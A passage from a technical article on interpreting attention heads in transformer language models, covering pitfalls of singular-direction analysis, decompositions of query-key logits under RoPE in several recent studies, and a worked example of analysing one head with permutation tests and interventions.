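This sum includes both the average key and the variation around it. In the example, the squared entries of the four channels add up to 400, 16, 2 and 2. The first singular direction is the shared channel, which has 400/420, or 95 percent, of the total. After the average key is subtracted, the first direction is the second channel, which separates animals from cities and has 80 percent of the remaining total.

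The head can distinguish sharply between tokens, though a researcher who saw the 95 percent might conclude otherwise. A query of (0.1, 5, 0, 0) has a dot product of 11 with each animal and −9 with each city. After division by √4, the gap is 10, so each animal gets about 22,000 times as much weight as each city. The first singular direction adds 1 to every dot product, so it has no effect on the attention weights.

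*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* found, without subtracting averages, that the queries or keys lie mostly along one direction in heads that attend at a fixed short distance. The paper concludes that content does little to determine where these heads attend. Its test with random tokens supports this conclusion, but the finding about direction would not justify it alone.

Singular directions of the weight matrices don't depend on a sample of text, but they can still mostly capture what tokens have in common. In the first layer of Gemma 7B, where the token embeddings lie roughly on a cone, nearly all tokens have a similar component along the direction these heads' weights respond to most strongly. A large response in that direction therefore doesn't show that a head distinguishes between tokens.

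A head's query and key matrices can change without affecting its scores, so it is safer to analyse their product. Li adds that measures of this product need a random baseline. One measure divides the size of the product's antisymmetric part, which changes sign when two tokens swap roles as query and key, by the size of the whole matrix. Random matrices average about 0.71 on this measure, so a ratio of 0.6 is below the random average. In GPT-2, none of Li's measures of this kind predicted which heads would be harmed by removing the antisymmetric part.

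Luger and colleagues use principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation around the average. It separated the three behaviours of the head that handles years, long words and newlines. They treat it only as a source of hypotheses, because keys can vary a lot in a direction that doesn't affect their dot products with the queries.

### Splitting the logit into interpretable parts

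A more direct approach is to split the logit itself. The cosine formula for RoPE gives one exact split, with a term for each rotary pair. Each term includes any bias in the query or key. This split shows which rotation speeds matter but not what a pair's content means.

Kamath and colleagues split the logit by meaning. They use sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions are called features, and many of them respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as names of aunts and uncles. Let b be the autoencoder's constant bias, f the sum of the active features at the query token, g the corresponding sum at the key token, and W the product of the head's query and key matrices. Without RoPE, and leaving out the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, the dot product is

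(b + f)ᵀ W (b + g) = bᵀWb + fᵀWb + bᵀWg + fᵀWg

For a given query, the first two terms are the same for all keys and cancel in the softmax. The third favours the same kinds of key for every query. Kamath and colleagues found such terms favouring names in the Aunt Sally example and correct answers in a multiple-choice question. The last term contains the interactions between features. In the Aunt Sally example, features for names of aunts and uncles on both tokens raised the score. When they removed these features from the key side in 3 to 10 percent of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other aunts' names.

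Kamath and colleagues list the terms by magnitude, so a large constant term could appear near the top even though it has no effect. They acknowledge that the list doesn't directly explain the competition between tokens in the softmax. They discuss RoPE only briefly, noting that it makes W vary with position, so the first two terms also vary with distance and no longer cancel completely.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) deals with the softmax directly. Its method, ACC++, splits a token's vector by the earlier model parts that contributed to it and by the singular directions of W. It estimates how much each piece affects the attention weight, then removes the most important pieces until the weight falls below a threshold. A contribution that is equal for all keys gets no credit. The method applies both the biases and the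 rotation to the token vectors so that it can use a single W for every position. A piece can still combine content with position, because rotation changes a token's components along the singular directions.

Franco and colleagues traced how Gemma-2 2B completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. An earlier version of the method, which replaced the softmax with a linear approximation, found 7,086 connections on average, while ACC++ found 215. They also changed how they define the pieces, so the reduction can't be credited to the different treatment of the softmax alone. An automated test found a description that fitted significantly better than chance for 63 percent of the pieces in GPT-2 but only 31 percent in Gemma.

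Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, need no autoencoder but must choose a feature in advance. For each query q, they take one key k⁺ that matches it in that feature and one key k⁻ that does not, and compute

E[q k⁺ᵀ] − E[q k⁻ᵀ] = E[q (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ]

Anything the two keys share cancels out, including a large constant channel. The singular directions of the resulting matrix show where the feature lies in the queries and keys. In Llama 3.1 8B, some heads pick out items of a requested category, such as fruits. In these heads, exchanging two tokens' key components in a five-dimensional category space moved much more attention between the tokens than exchanging components in a random five-dimensional space, though it did not move all of it.

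The shared part of the queries does not cancel. If every query is for fruit and the queries are nearly identical, the matrix is close to the outer product of the average query and the average difference between keys, which has only one singular direction. Lee and colleagues found only one direction for each of the five categories. That result may partly reflect near-constant queries, and the query-side direction may be mostly the shared vector. The exchange test avoids this problem because it uses the directions found in the keys.

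Lee and colleagues also show how much of each logit their chosen features leave unexplained. Even a large remainder matters only if it differs between keys, so it is better to subtract its average across keys before judging its size.

| Split | Biases | Terms equal for all keys | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| By rotary pair | Included in each pair | Remain until subtracted | Explicit in each term |
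| Kamath and colleagues | Separate terms | Remain in the list | Requires an extension |
| Franco and colleagues | Added to token vectors | Get no credit | Applied to token vectors |
| Lee and colleagues | Not separated | Shared key part cancels in the search for features but can remain in the logit | Not separated |

Researchers have observed some of these distortions in trained models, such as sinks with high weights but short value vectors, and nearly constant queries or keys that dominate the first singular direction. Others only follow from the mathematics, such as a constant term at the top of a feature list and a query direction that mostly describes the average query. None of these studies traces a mistaken conclusion to massive values in particular. A direct test would repeat an analysis with and without the shared part and check whether its conclusions change more in heads with massive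 values.

### Analysing one head step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a head in a RoPE model attends from a word to four earlier tokens. They have saved the queries and keys before rotation and calculated what each rotary pair adds to the logits. The table groups these contributions by whether they come from one large slow pair, the fast pairs, or all the other pairs.

| Key token | Large slow pair | Fast pairs | Other pairs | Logit | Weight |
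|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 46 | 0 | 0 | 46 | 0.84 |
| Earlier copy of the word | 40 | 0 | 4 | 44 | 0.11 |
| Previous token | 40 | 3 | 0 | 43 | 0.04 |
| Unrelated token | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.002 |

A researcher can remove the constants by subtracting each pair's median contribution from its column. The large pair's median is 40, so subtracting it leaves 6 for the start marker and 0 for the other tokens, without changing any attention weight. Subtracting the average would be equally valid, but the median keeps one unusual token from shifting the rest. The researcher has to subtract after rotation and separately for each query. This step is exact, but it doesn't explain the differences that remain.

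When the scores are split by pair, the large pair accounts for the start marker's lead, the fast pairs for the previous token's lead, and the other pairs for the earlier copy's lead. In a real head, several pairs may partly cancel each other, so the researcher should look at their sum as well as each pair alone. The split shows which pairs produce the differences, but a single text can't show whether those differences depend on position or content. For example, the earlier copy might score high only because it is at a favoured distance.

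The permutation test described earlier separates the effects of content and position. Using the saved vectors, the researcher gives the earlier copy's key a different position and recalculates the logits. If the contribution of 4 moves with the key, it reflects content. If another token placed directly before the word also gets the contribution of 3, that contribution reflects position. This version of the test isolates the head because the head's input vectors stay the same.

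Rerunning the model on shuffled text is a different test from shuffling saved vectors, because earlier layers then produce new vectors. The two tests can give different results for sinks. When saved vectors are shuffled, the 6 moves with the start marker's key, so it appears to depend on content. In a rerun where the marker is no longer first, another token may become the sink because it is now first. In that case, the head responds to a particular kind of key, but earlier layers create that key because of the token's position. Neither test shows whether the model needs the head.

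The researcher can intervene by replacing the large pair's contribution with 40 for every token, which removes the differences between tokens but keeps the constant. The logits become 40, 44, 43 and 40. The start marker's weight falls from 0.84 to 0.01, and the earlier copy's rises from 0.11 to 0.71, so the copy's contribution to the output grows about sixfold. The copy still has 2.7 times the weight of the previous token. The large pair therefore determines how much attention these two tokens get together, but not how that attention is split between them.

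Adding noise that changes the logits by a similar amount controls for the size of the disturbance. The researcher should also measure the effect on the model's predictions, because a large change in one head's output may not affect them.

Even if changing a head's attention doesn't alter the prediction, the head may still contribute to it, because other heads can compensate. Kamath and colleagues had to change many heads to alter a prediction, and they suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head starts attending to it. When they froze the attention of all the heads they weren't changing, they needed to change fewer than half as many to get the same effect. Running the intervention with and without this freezing separates a head's own contribution from the compensation by other heads.
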